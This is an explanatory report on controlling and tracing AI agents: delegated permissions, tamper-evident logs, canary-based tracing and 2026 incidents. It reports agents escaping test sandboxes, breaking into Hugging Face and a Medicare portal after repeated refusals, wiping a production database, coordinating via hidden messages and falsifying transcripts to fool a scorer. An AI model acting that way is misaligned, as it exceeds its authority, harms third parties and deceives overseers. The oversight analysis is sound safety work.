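Marta's assistant may hand the purchase to a specialised travel agent, also an AI, which may in turn use a payment agent. Each should receive no more authority than the agent that passed it on. If A₀ is the set of actions that Marta allows her assistant, and A₁ and A₂ are the sets allowed to the next two agents, the rule is A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ A₂. For the flight, the sets might be:

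- **A₀, the assistant**: buy one ticket from Airline A for less than €500 before Friday.
- **A₁, the travel agent**: buy one ticket from Airline A for less than €470 before Thursday.
- **A₂, the payment agent**: pay Airline A €462, once, within the next ten minutes.

If an attacker takes over the payment agent, Marta can lose at most €462 through it, and the money can only go to the airline. If agents could pass on more authority than they received, one weak agent in the chain could undo her limits.

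However, reducing authority at each step of delegation does not limit the total. The assistant could give ten travel agents permission to spend up to €470 each. Each has less authority than the assistant, but together they can spend up to €4,700. The more sub-agents an agent starts, the more important it is for someone to track their combined spending.

Most services cannot check even a simple chain of delegation. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a software vendor's blog post, describes agent A calling agent B, which calls service C. Service C often receives B's credential without the limits that the original user set. An existing OAuth extension, Token Exchange, lets an agent act for a user while recording the identities of both, which solves much of the problem when there is only one agent. With several agents at different companies, service C would need the limits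 from every earlier step. It would also have to trust every party that signed those limits and understand how each party describes permissions.

In October 2025, South's OpenID paper reported that OAuth worked well for agents inside one organisation's systems but might fall short across organisations, and that long chains of delegation lacked clear ways to reduce authority. MCP had not fully standardised how a tool's server proves its authority to the next service, so developers often built their own methods.

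A proposed standard called Transaction Tokens would carry the limits along the chain. In August 2026, NIST still listed it among exploratory specifications for this problem. At a conference later that year, NIST's Ryan Galluzzo said that standards are normally much more mature when his centre starts this kind of project, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. As of early November 2026, there seems to be no widely deployed standard that lets every service verify a whole chain. A company that runs all the agents and services can get closer to full verification by requiring them to use the same system.

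### A check that the agent cannot argue with

NIST's project on agent identity began with the February 2026 concept paper by Booth and colleagues, which consists largely of questions. Two of them concern capability: how to give an agent only the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do, and how to treat data that become sensitive only when an agent combines them. In September, NIST's cybersecurity centre outlined a demonstration of agent identity in software development, according to FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*.

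On 27 October 2026, NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). NIST pages now use "SI", for "super intelligence", where they used to have "AI", because an executive order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to use the new term. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* quotes NIST's view that "guardrails alone are insufficient" and summarises the principles. Three of them matter most for the transfer claim:

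- **Separation**: what an agent may do is separate from "what it decides to try".
- **Deterministic access decisions**: fixed rules decide, so the same request under the same conditions always gets the same answer.
- **Revocability**: someone can withdraw the agent's access.

The first of these matters because agents try things that nobody asked for. Biometric Update recounts a test of a workplace assistant whose job was to file access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request form and tried to grant the access itself. The attempt would fail if the assistant had no permission to grant access, but if it were using an administrator's account, the attempt could succeed and would look legitimate in the log.

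The case that limits will hold for a more capable agent is strongest when they are fixed rules enforced by something separate from the agent. The airline's software compares €512 with the €500 limit and takes no arguments as input, so a more skilled agent's better argument for spending €512 would have no effect. South and colleagues likewise conclude that permissions on resources restrict the harm a model can do even if someone tricks it or it is misaligned (pursuing goals that its user does not share). If another language model decides whether a purchase seems reasonable, the agent's argument does become an input, and greater skill may help. South and colleagues consider such natural-language rules useful but too unreliable to use alone.

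Revocation also works on an agent of any ability, as long as the counterparty checks for it. But a faster agent can do more before anyone notices a problem, so short expiry times matter more as agents get faster.

In practice, checks run on software that has flaws, and people configure them badly. US agencies including NIST published guidance on 16 October 2026 for organisations that train and evaluate agents. The agencies tell them to build controls on the assumption that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. South and colleagues argue from the design of the check rather than from trials against an agent that tries to exceed its authority. Their argument supports the claim that greater skill does not weaken a correct rule, but it cannot show that the rule covers everything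 it should.

### Permissions that are too broad

In May 2026, an agent at PocketOS, which provides software to automotive businesses, was doing a routine job when it came across credentials that did not match. It reacted by wiping the whole production database, along with the backups. According to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*, the chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking a user to confirm them. The agent needed no special skill to do this. Requiring a separate permission for deletions, or storing backups out of the agent's reach, would have limited the loss.

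Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, makes a similar diagnosis of recent tests by the UK AI Security Institute, in which agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet without escaping their test environment. The agents' access was wider than the authority the testers meant to give them.

Greater capability can also turn a narrow permission into a broad one. The Kantara Initiative, an industry group that works on digital identity, uses the term "identity drift" for cases where an agent's capabilities develop while its level of authorisation stays the same, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. Permission to run code and use the internet lets an agent do far more if it can find security holes in other people's servers than if it can barely write a script. This drift can happen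 without any change to the token if the provider upgrades the model. One remedy would be to tie the delegation to a particular model version, so that someone has to approve the permissions again after an upgrade.

### Credentials within reach

An agent with a narrow token may find a more powerful one. NIST warns that even a strictly limited agent may exploit *orphaned credentials*, which still work although nobody manages them. Biometric Update reports that in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents found working credentials for the company's systems and shared access information with each other. When an agent uses a stolen credential, the service applies the limits of the credential's owner instead of those on the agent's own token.

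A more capable agent will probably be better at finding such credentials, so it makes sense to keep them out of its reach. In his interview with Help Net Security, Thakker recommends that a separate program, called a proxy, attach a short-lived credential to each outgoing request. The agent never holds the credential, so it cannot leak it. If the agent has to hold a token, the issuer can at least bind the token to one machine.

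Thakker also lists ways this can go wrong. Developers may leave a *refresh token*, which a program uses to obtain new short-lived tokens, next to the short-lived one, so the agent still holds a long-lived secret. Or the proxy may attach credentials to any request the agent sends, so someone who hijacks the agent can use those credentials without stealing them. Security specialists call such a proxy a *confused deputy*, a trusted program that someone steers into misusing its privileges. The proxy therefore needs its own list of permitted destinations and permissions specific to each agent.

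### Harmless permissions that add up

Suppose Marta also lets her agent read her email, visit websites and fill in forms. Each permission seems reasonable for a personal assistant, but together they let the agent take over her account at an online shop: it can request a password reset, open the link in her inbox and choose a new password. The agent is allowed to read the email, and the reset link is valid, so the email service and the shop have no way to detect that the agent is taking control of an account Marta never meant to hand over.

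Companies have long used *segregation of duties* to deal with this problem among employees, for example by preventing the person who adds a supplier from also approving payments to it. Software can search an organisation's permissions for such conflicts, and the same approach could work for agents. But it only catches dangerous combinations that somebody has thought of, and a more capable agent is more likely to find others, especially if its permissions come from several companies that cannot see each other's rules.

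In this case, greater skill undermines the limits even though every check works correctly. The obvious remedy is to give the agent fewer permissions at a time, so that it loses access to the inbox once it has finished with the email. But this makes the agent less useful for long, open-ended work, the kind people are likely to want more capable agents for.

### Approvals that nobody understands

Designers often have agents ask a person to decide uncertain cases. NIST warns that agents that ask too often will train people to click "allow" without reading. It compares this to an attack in which criminals send login notifications to someone's phone until the person approves one. South's OpenID paper predicts that users will face thousands of authorisation requests as agents multiply. NIST also notes that an agent could use MCP's feature for questioning users to ask a user for her password, which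 would let it impersonate her.

NIST mentions "flight plans" as one way to reduce the number of requests. The user approves a plan of action instead of each step. But a plan is longer and harder to judge than a single step, so users have to understand more each time they approve something, and more still as agents take on larger tasks.

For agents that manage computer infrastructure, Thakker advises separating permission to propose a change from permission to apply it, and sending each change through the same review as a human's. Suppose such an agent submits a proposal with 600 changes to a company's cloud settings, one of which makes a customer database readable from the internet. The engineer reviewing it can open every line, but working out the changes' combined effect might take her days, and the agent's previous fifty proposals were fine, so she approves it. Her approval is genuine,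 and the system applies the changes, including the one that exposes the database.

Biometric Update recommends that high-risk approvals require something the agent cannot produce, such as a fingerprint or a tap on a security device, and that the record state exactly what the person saw. This prevents an agent from approving its own request, but it would not have helped here, because the engineer did see the change and approve it. A fixed rule that no customer database may be readable from the internet would have blocked the change despite her approval, and she could have understood that rule without reading the other 599 changes.

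## What can activity records show, and who can read them in time?

Suppose the customer database leaks a month after the engineer approved those 600 changes. The company will want to know which change exposed it, which agent proposed that change and what instructions the agent had. It could find out from an activity record if somebody wrote the relevant entries, nobody has altered them since, and somebody reads them before the damage spreads. Capable agents make the entries much harder to read in time, and a reader may also be able to infer less from them.

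### Who sees what

*Visibility into AI Agents* proposes that both an agent's provider and the services the agent uses keep activity logs. Separate logs could cover the agent's tool use, its written reasoning and the changes it makes to its memory. Real-time monitoring differs from logging because software checks activity as it happens and can block it without storing anything. For example, a messaging app may automatically delete an abusive message without keeping a chat history.

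Nobody is in a position to write the whole record:

| Party | What it can record | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Everything that enters and leaves the model, with the time and the account | What the agent's tools do on the operator's machines, and the effects elsewhere |
| Operator | Instructions, tools, files and approvals | What happens inside other companies' systems |
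| Tool or service | Requests it receives and results it returns | Why the agent made a request, and what it did elsewhere |
| Other counterparties | The agent's messages, calls or purchases | Which provider, session and account are behind them |

The operator can often see the most activity, but it also has the strongest motive to alter the record after an accident. A provider may be able to see everything that passes through its model but keep little of it. *Visibility into AI Agents* noted in 2024 that some cloud companies promised not to log business customers' inputs and outputs. Google still kept logs for 72 hours under its version of this promise.

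Even a detailed log can mislead someone who reads its entries one at a time. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) assesses harm across the whole sequence of events: what the agent retrieved, which policy the software checked, whom it consulted and where the command ran. The steps in the takeover of Marta's shop account, for example, look suspicious only when the same agent takes them in that order. The shop would have a record of the password reset and the new password, while the email service would have a record of the opened email. Neither company could reconstruct the takeover from its own log, and linking the two logs would require both to store a common identifier.

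### A log that reveals alterations

The company behind the hotel concierge might prefer that nobody learn what its agent knew about the flight to Rome. A *hash chain* makes it difficult to remove that fact quietly. A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard function computes from some data, and any change to the data produces a different fingerprint. In a chain, each row's hash also depends on the hash of the row before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents' permissions, computes it like this:

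hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁, n, entryₙ)

SHA-256 is a common hash function, and n is the row number. Here is such a log with three entries. Its hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Row | Entry | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Traveller asks for an oceanfront hotel in Naples | 0000 | a41c |
| 2 | Agent opens an email confirming her flight to Rome | a41c | 7be0 |
| 3 | Agent books a nonrefundable room in Naples, Florida | 7be0 | d952 |

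If the company rewrites row 2, its contents no longer produce 7be0, and anyone who recomputes the chain will see the mismatch. If the company deletes the row, the numbering has a gap and row 3 refers to a hash that is no longer there.

But the company controls the whole table, so it could rewrite row 2 and recalculate every hash from there on, producing a new chain that is consistent. To catch this, someone outside the company must already hold the old final hash, d952. *aiAuthZ* lets the operator export the latest hash to storage that nobody can overwrite. The company can still rewrite any rows added since the last export, so if it exports a hash once a day, it can still change records from the past few hours.

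With that outside copy, the chain shows that nobody has altered the rows it covers, but the software could still have left something out or entered something false in the first place. If the concierge's software never recorded the email, a chain with only the other two entries would pass every check.

Hash chains can allow some deletion for privacy. In *aiAuthZ*, a row's hash covers a fingerprint of the private content instead of the content stored in the log. The company can therefore erase old content, and anyone can still verify the chain. The traveller's email would be gone, but the log would still show what the system decided and when.

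### Finding what the log leaves out

To find a missing entry, an investigator needs a second record that the agent and its software did not write. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. Under the firm's policy, each external email with an attachment needs permission in advance, and the grant must name the recipient and the attachment. The agent's software logs what it sent, an authorization server logs the grants, and the mail gateway logs every delivery.

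For one email, all three records agree. For another, the agent's log shows the user clicking to confirm in the chat window and the gateway shows the delivery, but the server's log has no matching grant. If that log is complete for the period, this email alone refutes the firm's claim. For a third email, the server's log for the hour disappeared during a storage migration, so nobody can tell whether the agent had permission to send it.

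As the example shows, a single authenticated exception disproves a claim about all of an agent's emails, but supporting the claim requires a matching grant for every email and evidence that the gateway captured them all. Zhao adds that even complete records would not show what the user understood when she clicked.

*Hearsay* (2026) applies the same idea to the *harness*, the software that runs an agent's model and usually writes the agent's log. A separate process, which the harness does not control, records each request to the model and each reply in a hash-chained ledger. A program then compares the log with the ledger to find entries that were omitted, invented or rewritten.

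Giving examiners the ledger did not by itself improve their answers. Most of what they cited from it was the agent's own words. The ledger can show that the agent produced those words, but not that they are true. The benefit came from comparing the records by a fixed rule. That is encouraging for overseeing more capable agents, because matching two lists takes no judgement that a persuasive agent could sway. But the method needs an independent record, and if a harness calls a second model by some other route, this ledger has no entry for the call.

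### Record-keeping duties in the EU

The EU AI Act will require logs for some AI systems, but this requirement does not yet apply. Under *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, *high-risk* systems, which the Act singles out because of their use, must allow automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use. Logs for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

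An amendment in July 2026 set new dates for these requirements. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their purpose (the uses in Annex III) and from 2 August 2028 to those in products that EU safety law already regulates (Annex I). Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their designs later change significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

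Other articles cover what happens to the logs:

- **Retention by the provider**: Article 19, also on artificialintelligenceact.eu, tells providers to keep logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise. "Provider" in the Act means whoever develops a system or sells it under their own name, which may not be the company running the model.
- **Retention by the user organisation**: aai-institute's *Record Keeping* describes the matching six-month minimum in Article 26(6) for organisations that use the system.
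- **Access**: providers must open the logs to the competent authorities in an inquiry, as datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* explains. For companies that the EU's AI Office supervises directly, the amendment also lets the Office inspect premises, copy records and order a company to preserve data.

These rules will create useful habits and legal powers, but they cover agents unevenly. An agent that screens job applicants would probably count as high-risk, while one that books hotels probably would not. The Act also sets no method for establishing that a log is complete. Zhao observes that Article 12 requires events to be recorded without specifying which records would settle a particular claim about a system.

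### Tracing an agent through its provider's logs

An outsider harmed by an agent usually cannot use the provider's logs, because she doesn't know which provider to ask or which session to ask about. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) proposes a way to find the session without relying on the agent to identify itself. The victim of a scam call has the conversation and perhaps a phone number. The provider has the same conversation in its logs, linked to the account that paid for the model, but has no reason to single it out. The same gap existed during the Hugging Face attack, which was attributed only after the victim's investigation and OpenAI's own had connected.

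Chocron and colleagues accept that investigators can already solve individual cases with platform records, payment trails and warrants. They argue that this work is too slow for the number of incidents that agents will cause. Their method works as follows:

1. The victim reports the agent to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. That body places a marker, which the researchers call a *canary*, in something the agent will read, and notes when the agent reads it.
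3. It sends the marker and a narrow time window to each participating provider.
4. Each provider searches the sessions that were active in that window and produces a ranked list of matches, with the accounts behind them. It can warn or suspend an account itself, or pass the result on for investigation.

The simplest marker is a distinctive string, such as the reference code "RMA-7T4Q19" in a reply to a customer-service agent that won't stop sending messages. If the agent is already in contact with the victim, the investigator can put the marker in the next reply. Otherwise, the investigator has to predict where the agent will go and leave the marker there. If the prediction is wrong, the search finds nothing, but it doesn't implicate anyone else.

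In the experiments, exact strings worked almost perfectly whenever they reached the model. The researchers recovered every code they had placed in conversations and in the web pages of hacking exercises. Some codes never reach the model, because an agent's software may summarise a page or wrongly transcribe a code spoken over the phone. Even when another language model extracted the content of web pages first, the best-placed codes reached the model more than 60% of the time.

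For agents whose operators don't want anyone to find them, the researchers use a combination of content properties, such as a caller's mood, topic and way of speaking. Each property is common, but five chosen secretly at random may be distinctive when they occur within a few minutes. The provider uses a trained classifier to look for the chosen properties and counts a session as a match if it contains enough of them.

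The tests covered simulated chat conversations, web pages for an agent to scrape, and an agent attempting fifteen hacking exercises. With five properties, the results without any interference were:

| Setting | Properties needed for a match | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions matched by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
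| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

General rewording of the content before it reached the model had little effect on detection for web pages but reduced it to 83.1% in conversations. Against an operator who knew the full list of possible properties, detection was still 93.9% for web pages but fell to 71.4% in the hacking exercises and 19.2% in conversations. In other runs, such an operator's efforts to avoid detection also made the agent lose facts from its conversations and solve fewer exercises.

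Detection rates are high, but false matches are still a concern. If 10,000 conversations were active in the window, a false-match rate of 1.5% would put about 150 unrelated sessions on the list. A stricter rule that checks nine properties and requires at least six to match would reduce that to about 20, but it would also miss roughly one marked conversation in five. A large provider may have far more sessions running at once. The matches are therefore only leads, and suspending an account because of a single match would be reckless. If the agent is still active, a second marker could narrow the list.

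The rates themselves warrant caution because the conversations were synthetic and the false-match rate for the hacking exercises is based on only 150 sessions. In the web and hacking settings, the marked examples were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

The time a search takes depends on how many sessions were active in the window, not on the size of the provider's whole archive. The researchers searched for exact strings in collections of 2,000 to 13,000 sessions, and search time grew in proportion to the number of sessions. Searching the text as tokens, the units the model processes, was about twice as fast as searching it character by character. Searching for sessions with a given property takes more work, because the provider has to run a classifier on every session in the window and briefly keep the data the classifier needs. The collections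 tested are small for a major provider, although the provider could split a search across many machines.

This method works only if the provider keeps logs tied to accounts and answers requests. It fails under a no-logging agreement and doesn't cover self-hosted agents. Where a provider keeps logs, the method covers agents that carry no identifier, including those whose operators would never register them. But like an ID, the logs can link an agent only to an account, which may be in a false name.

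The method could also be used for surveillance. A government could place a marker on a dissident's web page and ask providers whose agents had read it. Chocron and colleagues require that requests be authenticated, have a legitimate basis, be limited in number and be recorded for audit. They also have the provider run the search, so that the requester does not see unrelated conversations. How well these safeguards work depends on the provider and the courts that oversee it.

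### More records than people can read

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that designers can have agents produce detailed records automatically, which in some respects makes their actions easier to inspect than those of human employees. It also warns that agents work at a speed and scale beyond traditional monitoring. For example, a company with 1,000 agents, each taking 2,000 logged actions a day, would accumulate two million entries daily. A person reading for eight hours at five seconds per entry would get through 5,760, so the company would need about 350 people just to read the log.

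Software will have to do most of the reading. Fixed rules are enough for some purposes. *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests that real-time monitors could flag transactions above a set amount, heavy use of computing power or an agent that starts many sub-agents, and pause the activity until the user approves it. Such a rule can pause activity in time however capable the agent is, as long as the activity passes through the monitor. But a capable agent could split a large payment into smaller ones, and a harmful plan may not break any of the existing rules.

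Spotting an unfamiliar plan takes judgement, and at this volume another AI system will usually do it. Oversight then depends on how reliable that system is. It could miss a subtle pattern, or raise so many alarms that people stop looking. If it wrongly flagged one entry in a thousand, the company above would have 2,000 false alarms a day. The log also includes text from the agent and from web pages it has visited, and instructions hidden in that text could mislead the monitoring system much as they mislead other agents. A weaker, cheaper monitor may be unable to follow a stronger agent's work, and one built on the same model may share the agent's blind spots.

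More capable AI readers will also help, so oversight won't necessarily fall behind as agents improve. A reader has some advantages over the agent it checks. It can review the same events several times, compare many agents and consult the counterparties' records. It can also refer a suspicious case to a person, along with the dozen entries that matter. Judging whether this is enough requires evidence of how well AI readers perform on agents at least as capable as themselves, including agents that tailor what they write to the reader.

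Some harms appear only across many agents, such as price collusion among sellers' agents whose individual decisions all look reasonable. Better reading alone cannot reveal these harms when the relevant entries are spread over dozens of companies that have no arrangement for combining them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists related concerns, including agents that coordinate through hidden messages and communication between agents that drifts beyond what humans can understand. In such cases, an investigator could have a complete transcript and still not know what the agents had told each other.

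### Actions are easier to establish than aims

The gateway's log can show whether an agent sent an email, but not whether it did so to help its user, by mistake, or as part of some plan of its own. Today, investigators can often look for the reason in the text a model writes as it works through a problem before acting. If an agent writes that it will delete the backups to free up space, that text is valuable but not conclusive evidence, because it may not reflect what led to the action.

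The evidence from models' written reasoning may not last. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* makes the general point that some oversight techniques rely on properties of current models that may not persist, and readable reasoning looks like one of those properties.

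Losing access to an agent's reasoning would weaken some uses of activity records much more than others. A bank that wants to reverse a payment, or a provider that wants to find a scam's other victims, needs to know what the agent did, not why. A sequence of actions can also reveal a good deal about the agent's aim. Someone who sees a password reset, an opened email and a new password in order can recognise an account takeover without seeing the agent's reasoning. Records of actions are least useful for early warning about an agent that is behaving well only for now, because every entry is accurate and harmless.

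### Keeping records before anyone knows what to look for

Real-time monitoring can only catch problems that someone already knows how to recognise, but people can search stored records for problems they learn about later. A provider that discovers a new type of fraud in June can search the logs from March for earlier cases and use what it finds to improve its monitors. An investigator could do something similar with the tracing method of Chocron and colleagues, because any sufficiently long and distinctive passage that the agent is known to have read can serve as a marker. A victim who remembers roughly when she sent the agent an unusual message may already have such a passage. This is the best argument for starting to keep records early, because nobody can create them afterwards.

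Investigating an agent's past behavior works only if the records still exist. *Visibility into AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that hires staff for a company and is supposed to choose people who will do well in the long run. A bias in its choices might not show for years, and by then the user may have replaced the agent with another that inherited its memory. An investigator would need the logs of both, and the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would be far too short.

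Longer retention adds to the privacy risks that identifiers already create. *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests that log holders limit both the detail they release (statistics, records without names, or full records) and the scope of access (everything, approved searches, or only specific records that someone has a compelling reason to see). It also suggests keeping more detail where the stakes are higher. US regulators already collect identifiable information about derivatives traders who trade above a certain volume, so that they can combine one person's trades across accounts and brokers.

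Statistics from the logs can be useful even to people who should never see the logs themselves. Hadfield and colleagues propose *model deployment cards*, which are regular reports, perhaps quarterly, from AI companies on how their models behave in use. A card could cover customers' misuse of a model and their attempts to get round its safety training. For agents used inside the company, it could cover attempts to escape restrictions, cheating on tasks and signs of collusion. Companies could publish some of this and restrict the rest to auditors or regulators. Hadfield and colleagues think the cards would not be much of a burden, because developers already have most of the data.

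A company can count only what its monitors find, so a rise in reported escape attempts might mean that agents were trying to escape more often or that monitors were catching more of the attempts. A company that monitored its agents less closely would therefore appear safer. Auditors could guard against this by examining a sample of the logs.

Incident reports from outside the company provide another check. Under the AI Act, organisations that use a high-risk system must report serious incidents to its provider and then to the authorities, as aai-institute describes. A hotel, bank or phone company that deals with somebody else's agent also sees effects that the provider's logs do not contain. If the agent runs on its operator's own computer, reports from these businesses may be the only records anyone but the operator has.

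## What did the agent incidents of 2026 show about tracing and stopping agents?

In 2026, agents from several AI companies broke into the systems of unrelated organisations. Nobody had told the agents to do this, and the companies running them were well known and cooperated once they understood what had happened. Tracing should be about as easy as possible under those conditions, but it took days in the fastest case and months in another.

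### Hugging Face and OpenAI, day by day

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit security flaws. One was an internal research model that it never meant to release. The agents were supposed to have no access to the public internet, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives this sequence:

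- **27 June**: A monitoring tool alerts staff to unusual activity in the research network. They trace it to the test and find agents exchanging messages through an internal service. The on-call staff advise that the test can continue.
- **5 July**: After another alert, staff discover that agents have taken control of that service. They take it offline and fix the weakness, and testing resumes on 7 July.
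- **8 July**: Agents reach the internet again.
- **11 to 13 July**: Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.
- **16 July**: Hugging Face publicly discloses the intrusion.
- **17 July**: OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected its data.
- **19 July**: An alert about OpenAI's own network leads staff back to the same test. They begin stopping it five and a half hours later, by which time the agents control more of that network.
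- **20 July**: The companies realise that they are probably investigating the same agents.
- **21 July**: OpenAI discloses its part in the attack.

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, uses OpenAI's talk at a security conference to date the company's inquiry as a customer to 16 July. On either date, OpenAI did not know that its own agents had carried out the attack it was asking the victim about.

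### How the two investigations met

Hugging Face could see what the attacker had done but not who it was. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion, and AI agents then analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Commercial models had refused to analyze the logs because they were full of attack commands, so the company used an open-weight model on its own machines. It concluded that an autonomous agent system was responsible and reported the attack to the police, but it did not know which model was involved and named no operator. DW reports that co-founder Clement Delangue later said the agent's sophistication had made the company suspect a leading AI lab.

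Some of this evidence was available only because the agents left it behind. The link blog skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a later reconstruction in which Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox. An operator trying to hide might have deleted those logs.

OpenAI had the transcripts and knew which models were running, but had not connected any of this to Hugging Face. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

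The match therefore came from ordinary forensic evidence and a courtesy request. Searching providers' logs for a marker, as Chocron and colleagues propose, might have found the match sooner. Hugging Face could have sent providers the name of the storage account as soon as it discovered it. The damage to Hugging Face was probably done by then, but OpenAI's test was still running and might have ended days earlier. The search would have had to include OpenAI's internal research runs, though, because these agents weren't running under a customer account.

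### What the August reports added

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. On the same day, two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It draws on six days at OpenAI, about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The researchers found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many of the agents had impossible tasks because of errors in the test. The researchers concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

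The agents named themselves so that they could work together. One took a new name to distinguish itself from an earlier agent with the same task, and it became a coordinator. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from it, directly or through other agents. The identifiers that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 link an agent to the instances it started. Agents that OpenAI had launched separately would have had no such links, so nobody could have told from their IDs that they were working together.

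The agents also looked for ways to falsify their transcripts because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read them for signs of cheating. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsifications, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it saw to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing and did not check its claims. The two findings could both be correct if OpenAI's monitors read a separate log, but an investigator who had only the transcripts would have read some false entries.

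Outside scrutiny also had limits. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading, and their data lacked a small fraction of the activity. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They add that they made some judgement calls partly with the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future in mind. According to The Decoder, METR had urged AI companies in late July, soon after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to independent investigation.

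### The Medicare portal

Australia's Medicare case involved a much longer delay. Services Australia, a government agency, runs a website with statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files there. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the system had refused the agent several times and the agent had kept looking for another way in, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

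Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and messages about the case, which the government published on 23 November. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, about eight weeks after the access, while reviewing past agent runs. It didn't tell anyone in the Australian government until 10 September, 29 days later, when it emailed an address that Services Australia provides for security tips from the public.

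Nobody at the agency looked at the email until the following afternoon. Staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, rated the incident as low impact and took the portal offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it only on 19 September.

At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that the company had waited to understand more of the facts first, but that he now thought it better to warn people even with only partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's own investigation would examine why its systems had missed the breach.

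### Who knew, and when

Anthropic and Google had similar incidents during their own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a security test in May.

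| Incident | Date of the act | Developer knew | Victim knew | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Of the intrusion by 16 July, of OpenAI's role on 20 July | Hugging Face found the intrusion, and the two companies together linked it to OpenAI |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | Emailed 10 September, confirmed 15 September | OpenAI, in a review of old runs |
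| Anthropic's tests | From April | By 30 July | – | Anthropic disclosed it |
| Google's test | May | By September | – | Google confirmed it |

A dash marks a date missing from these accounts. Hugging Face is the only victim in the table known to have detected an intrusion itself, and it is a technology company with AI-assisted monitoring.

### What the missing infrastructure would have changed

An agent ID that outsiders could read would have done little to help Hugging Face. OpenAI wanted to be able to attribute its agents' network activity, but it expected that activity to stay on approved routes. It had no reason to add an ID for outsiders to traffic that was never supposed to reach the internet. The agents also used the credentials of Hugging Face's own users, so a rule requiring agents to identify themselves would not have blocked their access.

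The Medicare agent's task called for looking things up on public websites, so OpenAI could have had it sign its requests. On 18 September, after OpenAI's email had arrived, Services Australia's staff were still searching their logs to make sure the agent had done no more than OpenAI said. A common identifier would have let them pull up its signed requests directly. Signing would not have revealed the breach, though, since nobody at the agency noticed anything to trace.

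More limited access would have helped in several places, mostly inside OpenAI. Many of its research agents shared one credential for the internal service, and agents used it to build their first message board. With separate credentials, staff could have seen more easily which agent wrote what and cut off one agent without disrupting the rest. OpenAI removed the shared credential in early July. Outside OpenAI, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, all of which still worked and allowed changes to the site. If they had expired after an hour, they would probably have been useless by the time the agent found them.

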